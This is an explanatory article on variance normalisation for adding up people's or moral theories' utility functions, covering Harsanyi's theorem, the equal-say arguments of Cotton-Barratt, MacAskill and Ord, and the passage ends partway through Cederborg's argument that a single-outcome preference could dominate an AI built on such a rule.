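# Adding up people's utility functions after rescaling them to equal variance: how the method works and how it goes wrong

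## What does it mean to rescale utilities to equal variance and add them?

Variance normalisation is a method for turning many people's preferences into one collective choice. Each person's preferences are represented by a utility function, a list of numbers showing how strongly she prefers some options to others. The method rescales the lists so that they all have the same variance, a measure of how spread out the numbers are. It then adds the lists up option by option and picks the option with the highest total. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, tentatively defend it as the best rescaling of its kind, because they think it comes closest to giving everyone equal say, meaning the same influence on the decision whatever they want.

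The arithmetic is simple, but the reason to rescale at all is less obvious and depends on where the numbers in a utility function come from.

### Utility functions and their arbitrary units

Suppose a town can leave an empty plot bare, build a swimming pool on it, or build a library. Ursula, a resident, likes the library best, the pool second and the bare plot least. Her ranking does not show whether she finds the pool nearly as good as the library or hardly better than the bare plot. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, measured such differences by asking about gambles. Suppose Ursula must choose between the pool for certain and a lottery that yields the library with probability p and the bare plot otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and the pool when p is close to 0, and at some value in between she is indifferent. Suppose that value is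 1/3. If the bare plot has utility 0 and the library has utility 3, the pool must have utility 1, because 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 0 = 1.

With more options, we repeat the question for each. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for all the options at once if the person's preferences over gambles meet a few conditions. She must be able to rank any two gambles, and her rankings must not form cycles. Her preferences must not jump when probabilities change slightly. They must also satisfy independence, which means that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third gamble. A person who meets these conditions always chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

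The 0 and the 3 were arbitrary. If we instead assign −1 to the bare plot and 5 to the library, the pool's utility at Ursula's indifference point is 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × (−1) = 1. The new list (−1, 1, 5) is twice the old one minus one, and it represents the same choices between gambles. Multiplying a utility function by any positive number, or adding any constant to it, never changes the choices it represents. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. The ratio of the gaps is the same in both lists, with the step from pool to library twice the step from bare plot to pool.

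So ratios of gaps are meaningful only within one person's list. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give the example of Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, who is choosing between beer and vodka. The two utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's difference in utility is twice as great as Bob's. They add that people seem to make such comparisons all the time, and that anyone who wants to add up satisfied preferences needs to make them. Greaves and Lederman identify the same difficulty in standard theories on which a person's well-being consists in having her preferences satisfied.

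The problem appears when we add a second person's utilities. Victor also likes the bare plot least, but he prefers the pool to the library, and he is indifferent between the library and a fair coin toss between the pool and the bare plot. His utilities can therefore be 0 for the bare plot, 2 for the pool and 1 for the library. Adding them to Ursula's gives 0 for the bare plot, 3 for the pool and 4 for the library, so the town should build the library. But Victor's utilities can just as well be 0, 2000 and 1000. Now the pool gets 2001 and the library gets 1003, so the town should build the pool, although Victor's preferences have not changed. (The numbers come from an online essay, *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons*; the town example is added here.) In the essay, the other person complains that Victor's counterpart cheated by multiplying by a large number. The complaint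 is understandable, but there was no correct unit to begin with.

### Why add at all?

The usual reason for adding utilities despite this problem is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) states it, the only method with certain desirable properties for combining individual preferences into a social preference is to take a weighted average of the individual utility functions. The paper notes that most applied welfare economics relies on this form.

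Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give the exact statement. Take n people whose preferences over gambles all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and a social preference over the same gambles that satisfies them too. Suppose that whenever every single person is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent as well. Then, whichever utility functions v₁, …, vₙ one picks to represent the people, and whichever function v one picks to represent society, there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that

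v = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b.

If society also prefers one gamble to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other, we can choose weights a₁, …, aₙ that are all positive.

An example shows what goes wrong with a rule that does not add. Imagine a chooser who judges each outcome by the utility of whoever does worst in it, and who judges gambles by the expected value of that figure. There are two people and three outcomes: P gives them utilities 1 and 0, Q gives them 0 and 1, and R gives them 0.4 each. A coin toss between P and Q is worth 0.5 to each of them, so both prefer the toss to R. The chooser sees that every toss leaves somebody at 0, values the toss at 0, and takes R against the wishes of everyone concerned. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* draws the consequence for designers of an AI that is to serve a whole population: agree on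 some normalisation and then add, since any alternative can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for every member. (CEV, coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to derive an AI's goal from what humanity would want on fuller reflection.)

The friend of the worst-off can avoid this problem by comparing people's expected utilities instead of their utilities outcome by outcome. The toss then wins, 0.5 to 0.4. But she now violates independence, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, because she values P and Q equally, at 0, yet strictly prefers a toss between them to either. It is fair to ask whether society has to obey those conditions, as Peter Diamond did in 1967 (cited by Fleurbaey and Mongin). The case for adding utilities is only as strong as the case for holding society to the same standard of coherence as an individual.

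Even someone who accepts all of Harsanyi's conditions gets only half of what she needs, because the theorem leaves the weights open. It holds for every choice of utility functions, and the weights simply adjust. Multiply Victor's numbers by 1000, divide his weight by 1000, and the social ranking stays where it was. "Give everyone a weight of one" therefore has no content until someone has picked a unit for each person. Fleurbaey and Mongin, who defend the theorem's relevance to utilitarianism, concede that they too have not shown the weights to be equal, and they regard this as a weakness from a utilitarian point of view. (Amartya Sen doubted that the theorem supports utilitarianism in the first place.)

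A normalisation is a rule for picking the units of each person's utility function. Once a town or an AI has adopted one, it can add the utilities with equal weights, and the result no longer depends on how Victor writes his numbers down, though it still depends on which normalisation was adopted.

### The calculation, step by step

Variance normalisation picks the unit by means of three ordinary statistical quantities. The mean of a list of numbers is its average. The variance measures how far the numbers lie from the mean: take the distance of each number from the mean, square it, and average the squares. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which brings the measure back into the unit of the original numbers. For a utility function u over n options,

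mean μ = (1/n) Σ u(x), variance = (1/n) Σ (u(x) − μ)², standard deviation σ = √variance.

One first lists the options, here the bare plot, the pool and the library, and calculates the standard deviation of each person's utilities over that list. Ursula's utilities are 0, 1 and 3, with a mean of 1.333. Their distances from the mean are −1.333, −0.333 and 1.667, and the squares of those distances are 1.778, 0.111 and 2.778. The average of the squares is her variance, 1.556, and its square root is her standard deviation, 1.247. Victor's utilities are 0, 2 and 1, with a mean of 1 and distances of −1, 1 and 0, so his variance is 0.667 and his standard deviation is 0.816. One then divides each person's utilities by that person's standard deviation, adds the results across people for each option, and picks the option with the largest total.

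| Option | Ursula | Victor | Ursula ÷ 1.247 | Victor ÷ 0.816 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare plot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pool | 1 | 2 | 0.802 | 2.449 | 3.251 |
| Library | 3 | 1 | 2.405 | 1.225 | 3.630 |

The library wins. If Victor writes his utilities as 0, 2000 and 1000, his standard deviation comes out a thousand times larger as well, at 816.5, and after the division his column is the same as before. This happens with every utility function: multiplying it by a positive number multiplies its standard deviation by the same number, so the factor cancels. Adding a constant to someone's utilities moves the mean along with them and leaves the standard deviation alone. The constant does survive into the totals, but it raises all of them equally and so cannot change the winner. (Some people subtract each person's mean before adding, for tidiness. It makes no difference to the choice,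 for the same reason.)

Ursula's utilities for the pool and the library differ by 2 of her original units, or 1.60 of her standard deviations. Victor's differ in the other direction by 1 of his units, or 1.22 of his standard deviations. Ursula's rescaled gap is larger, so her favourite of the two wins. Any comparison of two options depends only on these gaps, and each person's gap counts in proportion to its size relative to the typical spread of that person's utilities.

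Each person's utilities have to be divided by their standard deviation, not their variance, though informal summaries of the method sometimes get this wrong. The mistake can change the winner. Dividing Ursula's utilities by their variance of 1.556 and Victor's by their variance of 0.667 gives the pool 0.643 + 3 = 3.643 and the library 1.929 + 1.5 = 3.429, so the pool wins instead of the library. The two functions also end up with unequal variances, 0.643 for hers and 1.5 for his. Worse, the result again depends on the arbitrary unit used for each person's utilities. Multiplying Victor's utilities by 1000, to 0, 2000 and 1000, multiplies their variance by a million, so dividing by it shrinks them to almost nothing, and the library wins by 1.930 to 0.646. Making the variances equal is the same requirement as making the standard deviations equal, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord remark in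 a footnote, but only dividing by the standard deviation achieves it.

The same footnote defines variance as the sum of the squared distances, whereas most textbooks use the average. If everyone's utility function covers the same list of options, this difference doesn't affect how the options rank, because it multiplies all the rescaled functions by the same factor.

If someone is indifferent between all the options, their utility function has a standard deviation of zero, so rescaling it would mean dividing by zero. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord leave such a function unchanged, which doesn't affect how the options rank because it adds the same amount to each. If there are infinitely many options, there is no plain average, and the method needs a measure over options, which is a set of weights or probabilities that determines how much each option contributes to the mean and the variance.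 The plain average used above is also a measure, which gives each of the three options a weight of one third. Different weights would have produced different standard deviations.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord describe three ways to interpret the rescaled numbers and do not commit to one. The first, a bold one, is that people's preferences really are equally strong in this sense, so the rescaling uncovers a fact. The second is that there may be facts about who cares more, but fairness requires the collective to set them aside, for instance to keep a "utility monster", a person with enormously strong preferences, from dominating the collective's decisions. The third is that there may be no such facts, and the common scale is a device for reaching an equitable agreement. Unlike the third view, the second requires an explanation of why it is fair to ignore real differences in how strongly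 people feel.

### The same problem with moral theories

Most of the philosophical literature on variance normalisation is about moral theories, not people. Someone unsure which moral theory is right might rate how choice-worthy each option is under each theory (how strong the reasons for choosing it are), multiply each rating by her credence in that theory, and choose the option with the highest sum. Each theory's ratings have an arbitrary unit, just as each person's utilities do, so the sum is undefined until a normalisation puts the theories on a common scale.

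Average and total utilitarianism illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a policy would halve average well-being but quadruple the population. Total well-being would double, so total utilitarians think it wrong to reject the policy, while average utilitarians think it wrong to adopt it. Someone who gives some credence to both views needs to know which would be the greater wrong, but Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord observe that it is hard to see even how to begin finding out.

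The problem can arise even without moral theories, when a person is unsure about her own preferences. *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* gives an example. Someone knows that she prefers C to B and B to A. She thinks C is equally likely to be better than A by two times or ten times the margin by which B is better than A. She has to choose between B for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A. If A is set to 0 and B to 1 on both hypotheses, B is worth 1 and the lottery is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so she should choose the lottery. If A is set to 0 and C to 1 instead, B is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3 and the lottery is worth 0.2, so she should choose B. Only the scale differs between the two calculations; her possible preferences and her uncertainty about them are the same.

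Although the method is formally the same for people and for moral theories, not every argument about one case applies to the other. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord raise the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so if a theory attaches low stakes to a decision, perhaps one should represent it that way. Equal say is easier to justify for people because they have a claim to fair treatment. But people also have interests that others can damage, and a rule that is harmless for settling one's own doubts may not be harmless for governing. The 2020 paper concentrates on moral theories "for reasons of focus", though Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord believe that their arguments bear on both cases.

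### How the proposal arose

The older and more obvious way to fix the units is range normalisation, also known as the zero-one rule, which gives each person's worst option the value 0 and her best the value 1. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) Sen doubted that this was specially fair, since there were "other systems with comparable symmetry". His example gives each person's worst option the value 0 and makes her utilities add up to 1 over all the options. When everyone faces the same number of options, this equalises the distance between each person's average utility and her lowest.

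Sen's two systems can give different results with just four options. Suppose one person's utilities for W, X, Y and Z are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and another's are 0, 1, 1 and 0.4. Both lists already run from 0 to 1, so the zero-one rule adds them unchanged, and Y beats Z by 1.5 to 1.4. The alternative divides each list by its sum, which is 1.5 for the first person and 2.4 for the second, before adding them. Z then beats Y by 0.833 to 0.75. Each system applies the same formula to both people, so fairness here must require more than that.

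The same question later came up in discussions of moral uncertainty. Ted Lockhart proposed the zero-one rule for moral theories in 2000, calling it the "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories". In 2013 Andrew Sepielli asked why one should equalise the maximum and the minimum rather than, say, the mean and the maximum. Sen and Sepielli both used their alternatives to cast doubt on the zero-one rule, not to recommend a replacement.

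The case for variance as a replacement goes back to Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2013 paper *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences*. Even *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online essay that favours equalising the distance from mean to maximum, acknowledges that he did the most work on the variance version. Cotton-Barratt then wrote a paper with William MacAskill and Toby Ord, which the *Journal of Philosophy* published in February 2020. They reject Sen's and Sepielli's implied conclusion that every choice of normalisation is arbitrary. They introduce variance normalisation alongside two close relatives, MD normalisation, which equalises the average absolute difference between two options, and MADAM normalisation, which equalises the average absolute distance from the median option. They argue from the idea of equal say that variance normalisation is the best of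 these.

In 2025 Thomas Cederborg applied the version for persons to a hypothetical powerful AI, which he called VarAI. It works out a utility function for each of billions of people, rescales all of them to the same variance, and acts to maximise the sum.

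## Why equalise the variance rather than something else?

Sen objected that the zero-one rule is one even-handed rule among many, and the same objection applies to variance normalisation. The online post *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* goes through several rules that all satisfy the same axioms of continuity and symmetry. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord try to choose between such rules by asking which gives people, or moral theories, equal say.

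### What equal say rules out

They first state the idea vaguely, for moral theories: if someone gives two theories the same credence, the two should in some sense have the same influence on her decisions. They want a method for acting under moral uncertainty to be neutral between kinds of theory. If she is very confident of a theory, whether utilitarian, contractualist or a form of virtue ethics, the method should not generally lead her to acts that are very bad by that theory's standard.

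Average and total utilitarianism show how this can go wrong. Suppose someone fixes the units by assuming that the two theories assign the same value to any world with only one person, where the average and the total are the same number. Return to the policy of halving average well-being and quadrupling the population, and start from six billion people with a well-being of 1 each. Total well-being rises from six billion to twelve billion, while average well-being falls from 1 to 0.5, so the gain on one scale is twelve billion times the loss on the other. The philosopher Brian Hedden worked out that she then has to adopt the policy unless she is more than 99.99999999% confident in average utilitarianism, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) report in *Moral Uncertainty*.

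She could instead assume that the theories agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people. One unit of average well-being then counts for as much as 10¹⁰⁰ units of total well-being. Like the previous assumption, this gives one theory nearly all the influence, so average utilitarianism settles almost every real decision even if she thinks it is very probably false.

In the other example, someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a near-absolutist view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. The two views have a natural common unit, because a life can have the same value on both. But with that unit, a lie is as bad in expectation as losing 0.000001 × 10¹⁰⁰ = 10⁹⁴ lives, so she may lie only to save more than 10⁹⁴ people. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call such views "fanatical" and think it perverse that so small a credence in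 one of them should determine what she does.

Not everyone shares that reaction. MacAskill and colleagues note that Hilary Greaves and Ord, in a separate paper on population ethics, are inclined to accept that total utilitarianism swamps average utilitarianism in large populations. If one theory really does have more at stake, its dominance is not a flaw in the method. In the 2020 paper, MacAskill and his co-authors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories actually compare, but they agree that it matters for someone who wants to limit the influence of fanatical views or who needs a common scale where none exists.

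### The test cases

There are four candidates besides range and variance normalisation. Max-mean normalisation, Sepielli's alternative, equalises the distance from a function's average to its highest value. Mean-min normalisation, Sen's alternative, equalises the distance from the average to the lowest value. MD normalisation equalises the average absolute difference in value between two options, and MADAM normalisation equalises the mean absolute deviation around the median (the middle value when the values are ranked).

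Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare the rules using diagrams of four kinds of theory. Numbers make the comparison easier to follow, so suppose there are ten options and every theory's values run from 0 to 1.

A Top-Heavy theory puts nine options at 1 and one at 0. A consequentialist theory with a low ceiling on value and a very low floor has roughly this shape. A Bottom-Heavy theory reverses this, with nine options at 0 and one at 1. For a person, this is a single-outcome preference. A Bipolar theory puts five options at 1 and five at 0. A view that forbids every violation of rights and permits everything else might have this shape. An Outlier theory puts eight options at 0.5, one at 0 and one at 1. Utilitarianism with distant upper and lower limits is like this, since most options differ little in value and a few unlikely ones are extremely good or bad.

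The table gives the gap between each theory's best and worst option after rescaling. Each entry is the original gap of 1 divided by the quantity that the rule equalises. For example, the Top-Heavy theory's average is 0.9, which is 0.1 below its highest value, so max-mean normalisation stretches the gap to 1/0.1 = 10. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because multiplying a whole row by any positive number wouldn't change any decision.

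| Rule | Top-Heavy | Bottom-Heavy | Bipolar | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-mean | 10 | 1.11 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean-min | 1.11 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2 | 4.47 |
| MD | 5 | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| MADAM | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

Under max-mean normalisation, the Top-Heavy theory's gap is nine times the Bottom-Heavy theory's. If the functions belonged to people, it would take nine residents who each want one particular option to balance a single resident who dreads it. Mean-min normalisation reverses the ratio. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject both rules because they think the two theories, whose shapes are mirror images, should have equal gaps. They see no reason to treat an unlikely and very good outcome differently from an unlikely and very bad one. Someone who thinks people have a stronger claim to protection from disaster than to a windfall would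 disagree when the functions belong to people.

Range normalisation passes this test but fails another. It depends only on the two extreme values, so it gives the Bipolar and Outlier theories the same gap between their best and worst options, although the Bipolar theory has half its options at each extreme and the Outlier theory has just one. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family only by lying.

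If the family counts as four lives and the utilitarian range spans twenty billion lives, saving the family is worth 4 ÷ 20,000,000,000, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, of that range. Lying loses the whole of the absolutist range. Weighted by Sophie's credences, the prohibition outweighs her family by about fifty million to one. Even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%, the prohibition would still outweigh them by fifty to one. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call this incredible and take it as grounds for rejecting range normalisation.

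Variance, MD and MADAM normalisation all give the Bipolar theory a smaller gap than the Outlier theory, as intended. Whether the difference is large enough to help Sophie depends on the measure over options. If half of all options involve a forbidden act, the absolutist gap is 2 standard deviations, and her 1% credence reduces it to 0.02. Four lives outweigh that only if the standard deviation of the utilitarian function is less than about 198 lives. If options at the utilitarian limits of plus or minus ten billion lives have a combined weight of one in a million, they push the standard deviation up to ten million lives even if nothing else differs in value, and Sophie still may not lie. She may lie only if their combined weight is below about one in 2.5 quadrillion. MADAM normalisation does better than variance normalisation in this case because it does not square the distances, so a weight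 of one in fifty million would be low enough.

MADAM normalisation gives Bipolar theories comparatively little weight, and MD normalisation gives Top-Heavy and Bottom-Heavy theories slightly more weight relative to Outlier theories than variance normalisation does. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord find it unclear which of these results is right, so they do not claim that the cases decide between the three surviving rules. Instead, they look for a precise definition of "equal say".

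### Say as distance from indifference

A person who finds all options equally good has no influence on the outcome. As we shrink anyone else's utilities towards zero, her function approaches indifference and her influence fades. This suggests measuring a function's influence by its distance from the nearest indifferent function. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord imagine that every theory starts out indifferent, with the same amount of credit to spend on moving its numbers apart. Moving one option twice as far costs twice as much, and moving a second option as well costs extra.

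To turn the picture into a calculation, they take two options, A and B, and three functions.

| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | −4 | 3 | 4 |
| Option B | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Nearest indifferent function | (−1.5, −1.5) | (3.5, 3.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Distance from it | 3.54 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| Standard deviation | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Each function can be plotted as a point, with its value for A on the horizontal axis and its value for B on the vertical axis. The indifferent functions, which give A and B the same value, form a diagonal line. The shortest path from a point to this line meets it at a right angle, where both coordinates equal the function's mean. For T1, whose mean is −1.5, the path runs 2.5 along each axis, so its length is √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.54. T1 has five times as much influence as T2.

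To give the functions equal influence, we move each point towards or away from the line until all three are the same distance from it. If we keep the means and set the standard deviation to 1, T1 becomes (−2.5, −0.5), T2 becomes (2.5, 4.5) and T3 becomes (3.5, 1.5). The gap between A and B is now 2 in each function. The same construction works for any finite number of options, with one axis for each.

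Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord write that the distance equals the standard deviation. That is true if variance is a sum of squares, as their footnote has it. With the usual definition, as an average, the distance is

√n × standard deviation

for n options, which is why the distances in the table are √2 times the standard deviations. (MacAskill and colleagues define variance as an average and still describe the two as equal.) As long as every function covers the same n options, the factor does no harm.

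The factor would matter if the number of options varied. A function at distance 1 has a standard deviation of 0.71 if it covers two options and 0.35 if it covers eight, so equalising distance would differ from equalising variance. With infinitely many options, the distance can be infinite even when the standard deviation is finite. Multiplying each squared difference by the option's weight in the measure over options before adding solves this, because the weighted distance is exactly the standard deviation.

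The argument also assumes that distance is straight-line, or Euclidean. The l¹ distance instead adds up the sizes of the changes to every option's utility. The nearest indifferent function then gives every option the median utility, and the distance is n times the average absolute deviation from the median. Equalising this distance gives MADAM normalisation. The l^∞ distance counts only the largest change to any single option's utility. The nearest indifferent function then gives every option the utility halfway between the highest and lowest values, and the distance is half the range. Equalising this distance gives range normalisation.

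All the rules agree when there are two options, because each utility function has only one gap to rescale, but the choice of distance can change the winner when there are four. Suppose Yusuf gives options A and C a utility of 10 and gives B and D 0. Zoe gives B 10, A and D 2 each, and C 0. A beats B under range normalisation, 1.2 to 1. B wins under variance normalisation, 2.60 to 2.52, and by more under MADAM normalisation, 4 to 2.8. If Zoe instead gives A and D 3 each, A wins under variance normalisation as well as range normalisation, by 2.82 to 2.72 under variance, while B still wins under MADAM normalisation.

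Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favour Euclidean (straight-line) distance because it is the only one in this family that treats all directions in the space alike. They concede that this preference is partly mathematical taste, and that the geometric argument alone doesn't establish variance normalisation. The argument counts against max-mean and mean-min normalisation, which correspond to no natural distance, but it doesn't rule out infinitely many other rules.

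Treating all directions alike may have little to do with fairness. Rotating the space turns a change to one option into a mix of changes to several, so raising A alone by 1 counts as the same distance as raising A and B by 0.71 each. A town choosing between a pool and a library has no obvious reason to treat those changes as equivalent, even if it makes sense to do so in geometry.

### Say as the power to change the outcome

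Distance from indifference ignores whether a preference could affect the outcome. A resident who cares intensely about how two hopeless proposals rank against each other still uses up her credit on that preference. The 2020 paper's other argument starts from influence itself. It borrows the idea of voting power, which is the probability that one person's vote is decisive if every way the others might vote is equally likely.

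To apply this to utility functions, suppose the rescaled utilities of a large electorate add up to a higher total for B than for A. Then add one more person, who prefers A. She changes the ranking only if B's lead is smaller than the difference between her own rescaled utilities for A and B.

Suppose A's lead in the others' total is equally likely to be anywhere between −1000 and 1000. If the newcomer's gap is 1, she changes the result when B leads by less than 1, which has a probability of 1 in 2000. If her gap is 2, the probability is 1 in 1000. Doubling the gap doubles both her chance of being decisive and what she gains when she is, so her expected gain quadruples, from 1/2000 to 2/1000.

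In general, if f is the probability density of a tie between A and B in the others' total, and the newcomer's function u makes up a very small share p of the whole,

chance of changing the ranking ≈ p × f × |u(A) − u(B)|,

expected gain from changing it ≈ p × f × (u(A) − u(B))².

With more than two options, we add this up over all the pairs. Pairs are enough because the chance that such a small contribution affects three options at once shrinks with p² and is negligible when p is tiny. If f is the same for every pair, a person's chance of being decisive is proportional to the average absolute difference between two of her options. Her expected gain is proportional to the average squared difference, which is twice the variance if we count every ordered pair, including each option paired with itself. For example, Ursula's utilities of 0, 1 and 3 differ by 1, 2 and 3. The squares of these differences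 add up to 14, or 28 counting each pair in both orders, and dividing by the nine ordered pairs gives 3.11, twice her variance of 1.556.

So only MD normalisation equalises everyone's chance of being decisive, and only variance normalisation equalises everyone's expected gain. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to equalise the expected gain. They say a utilitarian cares more about prevailing in a decision about a million deaths than in one about a pinprick. Studies of voting power usually ignore this difference in stakes because a ballot doesn't record how strongly the voter feels, whereas a utility function does record how strongly one person feels about different decisions.

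But an expected gain needs a unit, and the normalisation was supposed to supply that unit. The proposed solution is to measure the gain on the same rescaled functions that settle the decision. This is circular, but it still determines a single scale for each person. Multiplying someone's function by 2 multiplies her expected gain by 4, so only one scale brings her gain to the common level. The resulting gains are equal in standard deviations, however, which won't persuade someone who doubts that a standard deviation is worth the same to everybody.

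### What the theorem assumes

Two of the proof's five conditions are technical. Other people's total must vary smoothly, so that the probability of a near-tie changes gradually with the size of the gap, and a boundedness condition keeps the relevant averages finite. The remaining three conditions express ignorance. Shuffling the labels of the options must not change any probability concerning other people's total. The probability density of that total must be positive almost everywhere, so that practically no pattern of support is excluded. Whether an option comes up for decision must not depend on which other options come up.

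The condition about shuffled labels is false for a real town. Suppose everyone knows that hardly anybody wants the plot left bare, and that the contest is between the pool and the library. A tie involving the bare plot then has practically no chance of occurring, so a resident's influence depends only on the gap between their utilities for the pool and the library. After variance normalisation that gap is 1.60 for Ursula and 1.22 for Victor. An extra resident with Ursula's preferences is therefore 1.3 times as likely to change the result as one with Victor's, and her expected gain is 1.7 times as large. Variance normalisation gives the two equal influence only on average over all possible contests, including those involving the bare plot.

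People's preferences are also correlated. Suppose a hundred residents face a long series of yes-or-no decisions, with the same sixty always on one side and the same forty on the other, and the gap in utility between the two options is always the same size for everyone. Adding one person to either side would never change the result, so by the test of decisiveness both sides have an equal say of zero, yet the sixty win every time. A group can have as much voting power as another and still lose every decision, because voting power measures what a small addition of support would do.

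The assumption that options are independent also fails, because people tend to put forward related proposals together. Someone who proposes a library, for example, usually proposes a cheaper one too.

One can defend assuming ignorance as a deliberate restriction. People who adopt a rule before they know which disputes will arise, or who will be on which side, have reason to judge it by its average effect over all possibilities. Researchers who study voting power take the same approach to constitutions. The defence is weaker where the utility functions are already known. Cederborg's VarAI would work out everyone's utility function before it acted, so its designers could not say that the functions were unknown. They would have to argue that fairness requires disregarding that information.

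### What the authors claim

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord conclude that variance normalisation is the best of the rules that put functions on a common scale by equalising some statistical property. Range and MADAM normalisation follow from the geometric argument if one changes the distance, and MD normalisation follows from the voting argument if one ignores the size of the gain. Only variance normalisation follows from both arguments, in each case from the version they find most natural. MacAskill and colleagues find the voting argument more compelling than the geometric one. They call the case for variance normalisation tentative, and it depends on those judgements of naturalness. Range normalisation also has axiomatic defences.

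*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, written by someone who worked with the three on the search for a principled rule, is less positive. It says that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because no normalisation clearly stood out.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord expressly leave open whether statistical methods are better than other ways of comparing preferences or theories. MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalisation, which they call variance voting, only for theories that cannot be compared in any other way. Where another comparison is available, they think the method can get it wrong. For example, one form of utilitarianism might count only humans and another all sentient creatures. If the options are an empty world, a world with 100 humans, and a world with 100 humans and 800 other animals, the humans-only theory values them at 0, 100 and 100, and the wider theory at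 0, 100 and 500. It seems obvious that the two theories agree about the value of the humans. But after we divide by the standard deviations, 47.1 and 216, the 100 humans are worth 2.12 on the humans-only theory and only 0.46 on the other.

Gustafsson raises a different objection in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. He argues that methods that avoid comparing theories, including variance normalisation, can prescribe a series of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices according to every theory the person finds at all credible.

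## Who gains the most influence?

Giving everyone's utility function the same variance can still let one person decide everything. Thomas Cederborg (2025) argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that this happens when variance normalisation sets the goal of a powerful AI. He assumes that this AI, VarAI, can find out perfectly what matters to each person, and asks what type of person would have disproportionate influence over it.

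Cederborg's answer is Bob, who gives one option the maximum utility and every other option the minimum. Cederborg argues that VarAI would do whatever Bob wants, even if billions of ordinary people consider it the worst possible outcome. He makes the argument in words, but the arithmetic is short.

### The size of Bob's gap

Suppose there are n options of equal weight. Bob's utilities are 1 for his favourite and 0 for the rest, so their mean is 1/n and their variance is (n − 1)/n². Dividing by the standard deviation turns his gap of 1 into

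n/√(n − 1),

which is close to √n when n is large. Compare someone with a two-level preference, who puts half the options at her maximum and half at her minimum. Her standard deviation is 1/2, so her gap is 2 however many options there are. Nobody who has a preference at all can have a smaller gap, because a list of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 1/2.

In the example of the town with the empty plot, the council might list a hundred possible uses for it. Bob wants a sundial and finds the other 99 uses equally worthless. Each of his five neighbours likes fifty of the uses equally and dislikes the other fifty equally, and all five like the library and dislike the sundial. After rescaling, Bob's gap between the sundial and any other use is 100/√99 ≈ 10.05 points. Each neighbour's gap between a liked use and a disliked one is only 2 points, so the library gets 5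 × 2 = 10 points and the sundial wins. With a sixth neighbour of the same kind, the library would get 12 points and win.

Against N such opponents, Bob wins once n/√(n − 1) exceeds 2N, which happens when n reaches about 4N². For eight billion opponents, that is about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. No council will ever list that many, but an AI that could rearrange the world in detail would have far more.

Cederborg adds that Bob also wins under MD and MADAM normalisation, and with far fewer options. MADAM divides by the average distance from the median, which for Bob is 1/n, so his gap becomes n. MD divides by the average difference between two options. Bob sees a difference only in pairs that include his favourite, which make up 2/n of all pairs, so his gap becomes n/2. Someone with a two-level preference still has a gap of about 2 under both rules. The table shows how many such opponents Bob can match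 in combined weight.

| Number of options | Variance | MD | MADAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| Options needed to match 8 billion opponents | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |

So variance normalisation is the least exposed of the three. (Range normalisation gives Bob the same gap as everyone else, however many options there are.)

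### A budget of squares

Bob has an advantage because nearly all the variance in his utility function comes from one option. If a function over n options has a standard deviation of 1, the squared distances of its values from their mean add up to n. With 100 possible uses, each resident's squared distances therefore total 100. A neighbour who likes fifty uses and dislikes fifty places every use one unit from her mean, so each contributes 1 to her total. Bob places the sundial 9.95 units above his mean and every other use 0.10 units below it. The sundial contributes 99 to his total, and the other 99 uses together contribute 1.

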